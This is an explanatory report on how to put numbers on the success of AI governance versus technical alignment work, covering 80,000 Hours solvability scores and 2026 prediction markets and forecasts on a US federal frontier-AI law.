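# Quantitative estimates of whether AI governance will succeed, and whether they can be compared with those for technical alignment

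## What would a number for the success of AI governance measure?

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most people in the field run experiments on current models. They look for deceptive or otherwise dangerous behaviour, try to work out what a model computes internally (interpretability), or build safeguards that would keep a misbehaving model from doing damage (AI control). A smaller number do mathematics about systems nobody has built yet. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that around 300 people worked in the field in 2022. It rates the problem as moderately tractable, but warns that this is highly uncertain and that researchers strongly disagree about which approaches will work.

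AI governance means the laws, treaties, standards, company rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of bringing them about. That work includes drafting bills on a legislator's staff, writing regulations in an agency, lobbying, and researching which policies would help. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose researchers took up AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Within a few years they were testifying to Congress about export controls on hardware, and the founding director had become an adviser to the president. Governance measures can be legally binding and enforceable, or voluntary.

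AI governance and technical alignment both deal with the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One danger is that misaligned AI systems seize control from humans, and the probability of this is called takeover risk. Governance also has to deal with people who misuse AI that works as intended.

Donors and job-seekers who worry about these dangers have to choose between the two fields or split their effort. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved governance above technical research at the top of its list of careers. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave four reasons, none with a probability: governance was the less developed field, industry had begun to push back against regulation, jobs were multiplying, and even a technical breakthrough would probably need policy behind it before companies deployed it consistently. A newer 80,000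 Hours list, *Top career paths*, puts technical research and several governance careers side by side and marks technical governance as a key bottleneck.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, has best guesses for each funder that add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some double counting and aren't split between technical work and governance. A donor who would rather not choose between the two can give to a fund that covers both, such as EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, though the fund's staff then face the same choice.

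It would help to have a probability of success for each field. For governance, though, "how likely is it to succeed?" can mean four things:

1. *A*, adoption: the probability that a legislature, an agency or a group of states adopts a given rule by a given date.
2. *C*, compliance: the probability that regulators enforce the rule and companies obey it, once it exists.
3. *R*, risk reduction: how far the risk falls if they do.
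4. *m*, marginal lift: the proportion by which one more person or dollar raises *A*, *C* or *R*.

### One licence, from bill to effect

Suppose a bill in the US Congress would require companies to get a licence from a federal agency before training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic that training takes). The bill and the probabilities attached to it below are invented, but the licensing requirement and the threshold both appear in the literature. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them, since someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a level that only a few companies could reach at the time.

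The adoption number *A* is an event forecast, the probability that a stated event happens by a given date. Suppose it is 20% for the licence becoming law by the end of 2028. That figure has to cover many steps. The FRONTIER Act, a real House bill from July 2026, would make frontier developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Representative Jay Obernolte hoped to see in November, with a possible floor vote in December. The Senate and the president would come next, and legislators can rewrite a bill at almost any step.

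So a forecaster has to know which version of the bill counts. This is set by the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecasting question resolves as yes or no. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and give the government power to block models. If that draft became law, whether the United States had a licence for large training runs would depend on the question's wording. A question about "government approval before training" would probably resolve as no, and one about "federal power to stop a frontier model" as yes. Two forecasters who agree about everything Congress will do could therefore give different probabilities, one answering 5% to the first question and the other 30% to the second.

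Some event forecasts come from individuals or panels, and others come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 20 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 20%. This is a rough estimate, because one person's bet can move the price a long way in a market with few traders, and a contract on a law in 2028 ties up the buyer's money until then.

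Even if the bill passes, people may not obey it, and the record of existing AI rules is mixed enough that *C* deserves its own number. Judged on adoption alone, New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a complete success. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use these tools to commission an independent bias audit. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

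*C* is also cruder than what it stands for, because companies can comply in part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises the White House obtained in 2023. The average score was 53% and the highest was 83.3%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), 11 of the 16 scored zero. The promises were voluntary, and the scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have done work it didn't disclose.

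Compliance with binding rules is no easier to measure. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that mention the European Union's AI Act. Of the 1,394 pages, 1,128 carried mostly short statements about who is responsible for compliance, with little about how anyone achieves it. According to the study, some publishers may comply without naming the Act, so the count is a better measure of documentation than of compliance.

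A licence would also have weak points. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a regulator could approve frontier models. The regulator and the developer first agree on how to keep training safe and secure. During training, the regulator writes the conditions for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. The regulator then checks the results and decides whether to approve the release. A company could release a model without permission, the regulator might fail to write conditions that are both achievable and complete, and a developer might be unable to prove that its model meets them. According to *Certified Safe*, none of these problems is insurmountable. This example uses an assumed *C* of 50% for the invented licence.

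*R* needs an outcome and a date. If the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 10% without the licence and 8% with a licence that companies obey, *R* is 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points. The same change can be described as a 20% fall in risk, since 2 is a fifth of 10. The invented licence also has a 20% chance of becoming law, so a careless writer could swap the two figures.

Even if every company complied with the licence, risk might not fall, because a dangerous model could be below the computation threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the amount of computation "a very imperfect proxy" for how dangerous a model is, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) records that the EU set its own threshold at a tenth of the American figure. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* offers a comparison from outside AI. Congress passed major laws on the opioid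 epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt primarily with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally produced fentanyl. The effect of those laws is hard to infer from the death count, which might have risen faster without them.

Forecasters estimate *R* with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters, lists conditional forecasts of policies among its methods in *About FRI*. For the licence, forecasters would estimate the risk of catastrophe if Congress passes it and the risk if Congress does not, then take the difference.

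But Congress would be much more likely to pass a strict licensing law after a frightening accident. Forecasters with this in mind might put the risk at 12% if the law passes and 10% if it doesn't, and still believe that the law lowers the risk in every situation where it passes. Subtracting these estimates gives the wrong sign for the law's effect, because its passage is also evidence that the world is more dangerous. To recover *R*, forecasters have to be asked to hold everything else fixed.

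### Multiplying the four

The expected fall in risk from the licence is *A* × *C* × *R*, which comes to 0.20 × 0.50 × 2, or 0.2 percentage points. Effort enters through *m*:

risk removed per unit of effort = *A* × *C* × *R* × *m*

If another million dollars of advocacy would raise *A* from 20% to 21%, an increase of one-twentieth, *m* is 0.05 and the million removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, or one basis point. This product is the marginal effect, the change in risk that one more unit of money or work produces. If the same million would instead raise *C* from 50% to 55%, by preparing the agency that will enforce the law, *m* is 0.1 and the million removes two basis points. If the donor waits until the bill has passed, so that *A* is 1, preparing the agency removes ten. In the guide that mentions the opioid laws, 80,000 Hours says that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than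 good ideas. That is a claim about where *m* is large, but 80,000 Hours gives no number to support it.

The numbers can only be multiplied if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. *C* has to be the chance that companies obey this bill if it passes, and *R* the effect if they obey it. In bargaining, sponsors might drop the inspections to win votes, which could double *A* to 40% and halve *C* to 25%. The product would stay the same, but a forecast of passage alone would make governance look twice as likely to succeed.

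Multiplying probabilities also gives a low result when a plan depends on many conditions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this point about Google's safety plan of April 2025, listing eight conditions on which it depends. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The essay recommends having several plans that fail for different reasons. The same applies to governance. The licence is one of many rules that might lower the risk, so the chance that some useful rule takes hold is higher than the chance for any single one.

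*m* is the hardest of the four to observe. According to 80,000 Hours, even after a policy has passed, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of policy research made a difference, or whether the policy was good. *m* can also be negative. For example, someone who ties AI safety to one political party may make every later bill less likely to pass.

### The same quantities for technical work

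The letters carry over to technical research with little change. *A* becomes the probability that researchers find a method that works by a given date, such as a way of training models that reliably stops them deceiving their overseers. *C* is the probability that the companies building frontier AI use it. According to the career guide to technical research, they might not if the method leaves a system unable to compete economically with less safe ones or stops working as systems improve. *R* is the fall in risk if they use it, and *m* is what one more researcher or dollar adds. The parallel is least exact for *A*, because a law has a text and a signing date, whereas no public event marks the discovery of a method that works.

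Two estimates, one from each field, are comparable only if they share the quantity, the outcome, the date and the assumptions about the rest of the world. For example, "a 20% chance that Congress licenses training runs by 2028" is not comparable with "a 20% chance that researchers solve alignment". The first is an *A*, while the second might be *A* or *A* × *C*, depending on whether "solve" includes companies using the solution. The outcomes also differ, since a licence is a means and solved alignment sounds close to the end itself, and the alignment estimate has no date. Comparing an *m* for one field with an *A* for the other is even less valid, as is comparing a solvability score (the share of a problem that a doubling of resources should solve) with a forecast for a single law.

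Assumptions about the rest of the world are the easiest to miss, because each field tends to assume the other will succeed. Suppose a technical researcher says a new training method would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, assuming every company uses it, which might take a law. An expert on regulation says a licence would also cut the risk from 10% to 5%, assuming the regulator has a reliable test for dangerous models, which is a technical result. Both estimates may describe the same 5-point reduction, which requires both the law and the test, so it could be a mistake to add them and conclude that the risk falls to zero. A donor also can't use either estimate to work out what the law would do without the test.

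## What do solvability scores say about AI policy work?

80,000 Hours gives whole problems, such as AI risk or factory farming, a solvability score, which is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. The score is one term in a formula, and it is the closest the charity has come to publishing an estimate of how much additional work would achieve.

### How the formula works

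80,000 Hours wants to know how much good one more dollar or person would do on a given problem. That is hard to estimate directly, so the charity breaks it into three factors:

- Scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability: share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness: proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in spending each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Neglectedness matters because a dollar goes further in a small field. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion.

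Solvability began as a qualitative rating, which did not fit this algebra. 80,000 Hours gave it the doubling definition in February 2017, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. As a guide, the charity suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and by only 1% where it is slow. The new definition made the model "mathematically clean", though the charity admitted that assigning the scores was still difficult.

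The same revision restricted neglectedness to resources that people spend intending to solve the problem. A company's work to make its chatbot more reliable in order to sell it doesn't count, even if that work also makes AI safer. Such work lowers the solvability score instead, because doubling the deliberate effort achieves less when other people are already doing much of the useful work.

The charity scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying quantities. A solvability score of 8 means that a doubling would solve the whole problem. A score of 6 means it would solve 10%, 4 means 1%, and 0 means 0.01%.

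### A worked example

Robert Wiblin's profile of AI risk, which 80,000 Hours published in 2017, has all three inputs. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%, for a scale score of 15 out of 16. Annual funding was $10 million, for a neglectedness score of 8 out of 12. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%, for example from 5% to 4.95%, for a solvability score of 4 out of 8.

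Suppose the risk is 3%, roughly the middle of Wiblin's range on a logarithmic scale. Another $10 million a year would then remove 1% of that risk, which is 0.03 percentage points, or three basis points. Each extra million a year would remove 0.3 basis points on average.

The scores give a matching answer. They add up to 27, and 80,000 Hours' conversion table equates a total of 28 with one extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. A total one point lower means about a third of that effect, or about 0.0003 percentage points per person. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to about 100 full-time staff, and dividing 0.03 percentage points by 100 also gives 0.0003.

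80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish logarithmically, so the reduction per million varies around this average. The first extra million would remove about 0.41 basis points and the tenth about 0.22. A bigger uncertainty is that the definition doesn't specify how long the doubling has to last. If spending $10 million once removes the three basis points, work on AI risk looks very cost-effective. If people have to spend an extra $10 million every year for the whole century, the cost is $1 billion and each million removes a hundredth as much risk.

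### Every solvability figure for AI risk

The earliest numerical ranking dates from 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first among ten areas that year and considered it over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, which came last. Solvability was still a qualitative rating within the overall score.

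Wiblin's 1% followed in 2017. It reappears in an undated thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user called OmariZi asked why 80,000 Hours ranked some problems above others with similar ratings. A commenter named Ben answered by quoting a later version of the AI profile.

Benjamin Hilton rewrote the profile in 2022 and replaced the percentage with words. The current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), also rates solvability in words.

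| Version | Solvability | Size of the risk | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, 2017 | 4 out of 8; doubling effort cuts the existing risk by around 1% | 1–10% within 100 years | $10 million a year |
| Text quoted to OmariZi, undated | "moderately tractable"; doubling effort cuts the most serious risks by around 1% | about 10% within 100 years | about $100 million a year |
| Hilton, 2022 | "moderately tractable", with high uncertainty | around 10% within 100 years | about $50 million in 2020; around 300 people |
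| Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025 | "tractable" | estimates from other people, from under 0.001% to over 77% | a few thousand people |

80,000 Hours has published one solvability percentage for AI risk, 1%, which it used in at least two versions of the profile and then dropped. Wiblin presented it as the charity's own judgement. He listed the people the charity had consulted, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, but didn't attribute the figure to any of them.

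Experience can't confirm or refute a figure this small. Going from $10 million to $100 million a year takes a little over three doublings. If each doubling cut the risk by 1%, three would have lowered a 10% risk to about 9.7%, and no existing method could detect that change.

80,000 Hours appears never to have published a separate solvability score for AI policy. Wiblin listed technical research and policy research as two ways of working on one problem, and according to the text quoted to OmariZi, its funding figure covers both. The charity has since split AI risk into several problems, but by type of threat rather than type of work. For example, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced a separate profile on AI-enabled power grabs. In the profile on power-seeking AI, Fenwick and Qureshi list technical approaches such as interpretability next to policies such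 as liability law, without estimating how much either would achieve.

### The case for policy careers, made in words

80,000 Hours argues for policy careers in its career reviews, which are separate from its problem profiles. An early version, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, said people who succeed would have a chance to contribute significantly to what may be the most important issue of the coming century. It told readers to judge whether they had a reasonable chance of getting one of the top jobs. A later version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about which strategies would be best. Introducing a recording of the review, Fenwick said the path could be "many people's highest-impact option" and warned readers to be very careful not to make the threats worse.

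80,000 Hours notes on its page about US government roles that the government has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. Decision makers often defer to congressional staff and agency employees, so 80,000 Hours thinks even fairly junior people can make a big difference, particularly if they are already in place when there is a chance to pass a policy.

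The numbers in these reviews measure political support. The page on government roles cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* opens with the House's 369–22 vote in January 2026 to close a loophole that gave companies remote access to controlled chips. Both figures are evidence about whether Congress will adopt a rule, but not about how much the rule would reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours itself distinguishes wanting regulation from getting useful regulation.

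No number supported the move of governance to the top of the career ranking in August 2024 either. Besides the four reasons already described, 80,000 Hours had several more:

- Experts were increasingly excited about technical AI governance, which uses technical expertise to shape policy, for instance on access to computing power.
- People with strong technical records were choosing governance because they thought they could do more there.
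- Policy jobs inside AI companies had turned out to matter more than the charity had thought.
- Governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier.
- Governance could buy time for technical researchers to improve their safety measures.
- Governance also addresses dangers other than misalignment, such as catastrophic misuse and stable totalitarianism.

Some of these reasons could be included in the formula if anyone put numbers on them. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that dangers other than misalignment account for most of the potential bad outcomes. Suppose they account for half, and that governance addresses all the dangers while technical research addresses only misalignment. Governance then has twice the scale, which adds 0.6 points to its logarithmic score.

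Neglectedness adds another 0.6 points. Hilton's 300 people include both fields, and about two-thirds of them did technical research, so technical researchers outnumbered everyone in strategy, policy and advocacy by about two to one. The combined advantage of 1.2 points is a factor of four, which would be decisive if the two fields were equally solvable. But technical research could easily have a larger advantage in solvability. For example, although 80,000 Hours counted industry pushback in favour of governance, it may mean either that advocates need more help or that a well-funded opponent will defeat them anyway.

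### What a score for the whole problem leaves out

The 1% covers both fields, which is its most serious limitation for someone choosing between them. In Hilton's proportions, a doubling would add 200 technical researchers and 100 people in policy. Suppose that together they cut the risk by 1%. If the technical researchers account for nine-tenths of the cut, each of them achieves 4.5 times as much as a policy person. If the policy people account for nine-tenths, each achieves 18 times as much as a technical researcher. Both splits are invented, but either is consistent with the published score. The contributions may not even be separable in cases like the licence and the test for dangerous models, where each needs the other.

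The score also describes the effect of doubling all the effort on a problem, whereas a job-seeker adds one person. In policy, one person's effect depends heavily on timing. Someone who can draft an AI bill may contribute far more in the month when a committee takes one up than in the two years before. 80,000 Hours uses expected values, so a 1% chance of eliminating the risk gets the same solvability score as a certainty of reducing it by 1%. That is reasonable for ranking problems, but the score doesn't show whether policy work succeeds gradually or in rare large wins, which someone planning a career would want to know.

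The scale also has no place for work that does harm. The lowest solvability score, 0, stands for a doubling that solves 0.01% of the problem, and a logarithmic scale can't represent zero or negative progress. Wiblin called policy research especially difficult because it is easy to do more harm than good. Someone could, for example, encourage an arms race by promoting AI as a strategic advantage over rivals. The page on government roles warns that they carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance paths, partly because governments are slow to reverse bad policies. Scorers could subtract the expected harm first, but then a safe field with modest benefits could get the same score as a risky one with large benefits and large harms.

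80,000 Hours also leaves personal fit out of the formula, deliberately, because it differs from person to person. Yet fit can outweigh everything else in the formula. In its current advice on choosing problems, 80,000 Hours says that people may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. That is equivalent to four points on the solvability scale, the difference between a problem where doubling the effort solves 1% of it and one where doubling the effort solves all of it. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, so for many readers the value of AI policy work in Washington is close to zero, however solvable the problem is.

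### Are rough scores good enough for ranking?

80,000 Hours describes the conversion from scores to impact as extremely approximate and recommends using the scores only for relative comparisons. On its current page on problems, the charity says it is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways. The argument for scoring anyway is that people who refuse to compare problems still end up choosing among them, with less thought, and that educated guesses do better than random choice.

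Ben's answer to OmariZi shows why this defence works for comparing problems. OmariZi had noticed that AI risk and factory farming had similar ratings but were ranked far apart. Ben replied that the ranking was partly a judgement call, and that the charity considered the scale of AI risk 100 to 1,000 times larger. With a gap that wide, AI risk would still rank higher even if its solvability figure were ten times too high.

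Technical research and policy work are similar in scale because both aim largely at the same catastrophe. Comparing them therefore depends mostly on neglectedness, which people can roughly count, and solvability, which 80,000 Hours considers the hardest of the three factors to score. The charity is reasonably confident that one problem is more effective to work on than another only when their total scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. Even if it scored AI policy separately, the scores could distinguish the two fields only if a person in one did about 100 times as much good as a person in the other.

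## How likely do forecasters think binding national rules on frontier AI are?

Most public forecasts of binding rules on frontier AI are about whether the United States will pass a new federal law by the end of a given year. The one with the most forecasters is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates. On 26 July 2026, 820 forecasters on its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of this happening during 2026. Between March and June, prediction markets on similar questions had ranged from 9% to 35%.

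All of these are forecasts of adoption, the *A* in the licence example.

### Prices and the money behind them

The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi listed contracts on a federal AI law in 2026. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* pays out if a qualifying bill becomes law by 31 December 2026. Kalshi's contract has the same deadline but a different list of qualifying provisions.

Several websites have republished the exchanges' prices from particular days. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* gives Kalshi's price in March, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* gives it in June. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* gives Polymarket's price in May, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* gives it in early June, and CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* gives it a week later. Manifold's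 *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is a play-money market that settles according to the Metaculus question.

| Date in 2026 | Platform | Chance of yes | People or money behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Kalshi | 32% | no figure | Solflare |
| mid-May | Polymarket | 28% | $98,173 traded in total | Polymarket |
| 18 May | Polymarket | 30% | nothing traded in the previous 24 hours | Orrery |
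| May | Manifold | 26% | 34 traders, play money | Manifold |
| 3 June | Polymarket | 9% | about $99,000 traded in total | ClearMarket |
| 3 June | Kalshi | 17% | $7,123 traded in total, $31 of it in the previous 24 hours | ClearMarket |
| 11 June | Polymarket | 35% | $14 traded in the previous 24 hours | CoinRithm |
| 26 July | Metaculus | 21% | 820 forecasters | Metaculus |

Polymarket's price fell by 21 points between 18 May and 3 June on roughly $1,000 of trading, as the total traded since the contract opened rose from $98,200 to about $99,000. Eight days later the price had almost quadrupled. On a different day, Orrery recorded a 7-point drop to 23% and a volume of $151.51.

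Two events in June could have moved the price. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and national security. It asks, but does not require, developers to give the government early access to frontier models, according to the law firm Brooks Pierce's summary, *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft bill that became the FRONTIER Act. A trader might reasonably have sold after the first event and bought after the second. But the market had so little money in it that one or two people placing small orders for any reason could have caused the same swing.

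### What a thin market can show

CoinRithm's 35% is the midpoint between the highest bid for a Yes contract on 11 June, which was 20 cents, and the lowest asking price, which was 50 cents. Nobody was offering to trade at 35 cents. Someone who thought the chance of a law was between 20% and 50% had no reason to trade, because buying would cost more than they thought the contract was worth and selling would bring in less. The quotes are therefore compatible with any belief in that range.

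There was also little money to be made by correcting the price. Suppose a forecaster was sure that the real chance was 15%. If she bet $300 against the law by buying No at 80 cents, she would get 375 contracts worth 85 cents each on average. Her expected profit would be about $19 before fees, and she couldn't collect it until the end of the year. Betting more wouldn't have made her much more, since CoinRithm put the market's liquidity at only $782. For almost anyone qualified to read the bills, the few hours it would take are worth more than $19.

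The number of traders overstates how many people set the price. On 11 June, Struct listed 597 traders for *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* and $96,465 traded in total. That total is a little less than ClearMarket's figure from the week before, so the sites evidently count differently. The 597 include everyone who had ever bought or sold the contract. The price on a given day depends on the few who have orders waiting, and most of the 597 may have stopped following the question months earlier.

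Even markets on much better-known events can be biased. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a study of 645 primary elections by the Campaign for Accountability. In the races the watchdog group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied the day before the vote. This is a single analysis by an advocacy group, and primaries differ from legislation, but there is no comparable study of contracts on laws, and too few such contracts have settled to do one.

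Some of the forecasters may not be people, or may be relying on AI for their estimates. One Manifold trader had bet against a federal safety rule at 12%, then changed sides in May 2026 after getting an estimate of 45% from a Google language model with web access. The trader's reasons included the progress of the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age verification. But the question excludes rules that apply because of a system's audience or application, so the GUARD Act probably wouldn't count. Other traders could make the same mistake if they bet on AI regulation in general without checking the criteria.

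The prices in the table suggest that the traders didn't expect a law in 2026, since none is above 35% on any platform. But the prices don't establish whether the chance was nearer 10% or 30%, and a donor who multiplied *A* by the other quantities would get an answer three times as large with 30% as with 10%.

### What would count as a yes

The Metaculus question comes closest to covering binding rules on frontier AI. To count, a requirement must be meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse, and must apply because the model is highly capable or general-purpose. Examples include risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reports. Rules on privacy, copyright or government purchasing don't count.

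The exchanges use lists of restrictions instead. Polymarket lists four: a ban on creating or releasing specific systems, limits on training, limits on use, and required human oversight. Kalshi lists the first three, for products that use large language models, and adds limits on Americans' use of foreign products and on sales of American products abroad.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project of the research organisation RAND, used a fourth set of criteria when it asked about a federal law in 2025. Its question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* required a bill that mentions AI explicitly, creates binding requirements and goes beyond general technology law. Funding for research, committees to study AI, and new agency rules under existing laws were not enough.

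The table applies the four sets of criteria to different kinds of rule. "Arguable" marks cases where the wording could support either answer.

| Rule | Polymarket | Kalshi, 2026 | Metaculus | RAND, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order requiring safety tests | no | no | yes | no |
| Ban on releasing the most capable models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit on training data, to protect copyright | yes | yes | no | arguable |
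| Ban on chatbots in one line of business | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Required human review of AI decisions in one industry | yes | arguable | no | yes |
| Required audits and incident reports for frontier models | arguable | no | yes | yes |
| Ban on Americans using a foreign chatbot | arguable | yes | no | arguable |

Several of these laws would make a contract pay out without addressing catastrophic risk. If Congress barred companies from using chatbots to collect debts, both exchanges would have to settle their contracts as yes. A law that stopped developers from training on newspaper articles without permission should also count, because both lists mention restricting access to previously available data.

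Rules that bear directly on frontier AI can fail the same test. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its provisions concern disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, none of which is on either exchange's list. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review. Polymarket's payout might depend on whether a bill "forbids" a model's release by giving an official the power to ban it. The Act would clearly qualify on Metaculus and under RAND's criteria.

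The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, could lead Polymarket and Kalshi to resolve their markets differently. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, which sounds like human oversight, a category that Polymarket counts and Kalshi doesn't list. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator sells access to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

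The questions also treat vetoes differently. RAND's criteria allow for Congress overriding a veto, and Kalshi's contract requires only that a bill become law. Polymarket's rules require the bill to be "signed into federal law", which, read literally, excludes a law passed over a veto. This difference matters when the president opposes AI regulation.

So a price on one of the exchanges could be higher or lower than the chance of a binding frontier rule. Suppose a contract is correctly priced at 20%, with 15 of those points coming from narrow laws, such as the ban on debt-collecting chatbots, and the other 5 from binding frontier rules. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a frontier law on audits and incident reports that wouldn't count toward the contract. The chance of a binding frontier rule is then 5% plus 5%, or 10%, which is half the price. With different hypothetical numbers, it could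 be higher than the price.

Metaculus has the better criteria for this purpose, but its 21% includes executive orders, which a president can issue without Congress and a successor can revoke, so the chance of a statute alone must have been lower. The watered-down executive order is listed beside the forecast as a reason for a lower probability, so at least some forecasters had been hoping the question would resolve yes through an executive order rather than a statute.

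### The rules that exist

As of December 2026, the United States had no federal law imposing safety requirements on frontier models in general. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. In its question, RAND described the act as a rule about content that doesn't directly regulate AI systems.

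The 2026 bills ran out of time before the midterm elections. In mid-September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the window before the elections "essentially shut", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Later that month, the White House and leading AI companies signed a safety accord. It is voluntary, so it doesn't count under any of the 2026 questions.

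Other governments have gone further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also passed an AI safety bill, S.B. 315, according to a review of 2026 legislation by ML Strategies, a government-relations firm.

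A forecaster who looked only at federal law would therefore underestimate how much binding regulation American companies already face. The big developers sell in Europe and operate in California, so European and Californian rules apply to them without any act of Congress. A federal law would add less than if it were the first rule anywhere, and it might even remove some existing requirements.

This is because federal law can override (preempt) state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are much the same subjects the California law covers. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones standing. Either version would count as a yes on Metaculus. If the original passed and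 its requirements were weaker than what states would have adopted, that yes would be a loss for safety.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a legislative framework in March, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. State of AI, an annual review of the field, points out that the order can't erase a state statute, though pressure can still work. In Utah, a frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the Senate let it die after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

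### How the 2025 forecasts did

Forecasts of a federal law in 2025 can now be scored. RAND's crowd gave a final probability of 1%, and no such law passed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the forecast was already 1% in August 2025. RAND's results table doesn't give the number of forecasters. Polymarket's 2025 contract had the same four clauses as its current one and also settled as no. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025* puts the contract's lifetime volume at $128,900, while Struct lists $110,000 and 499 traders.

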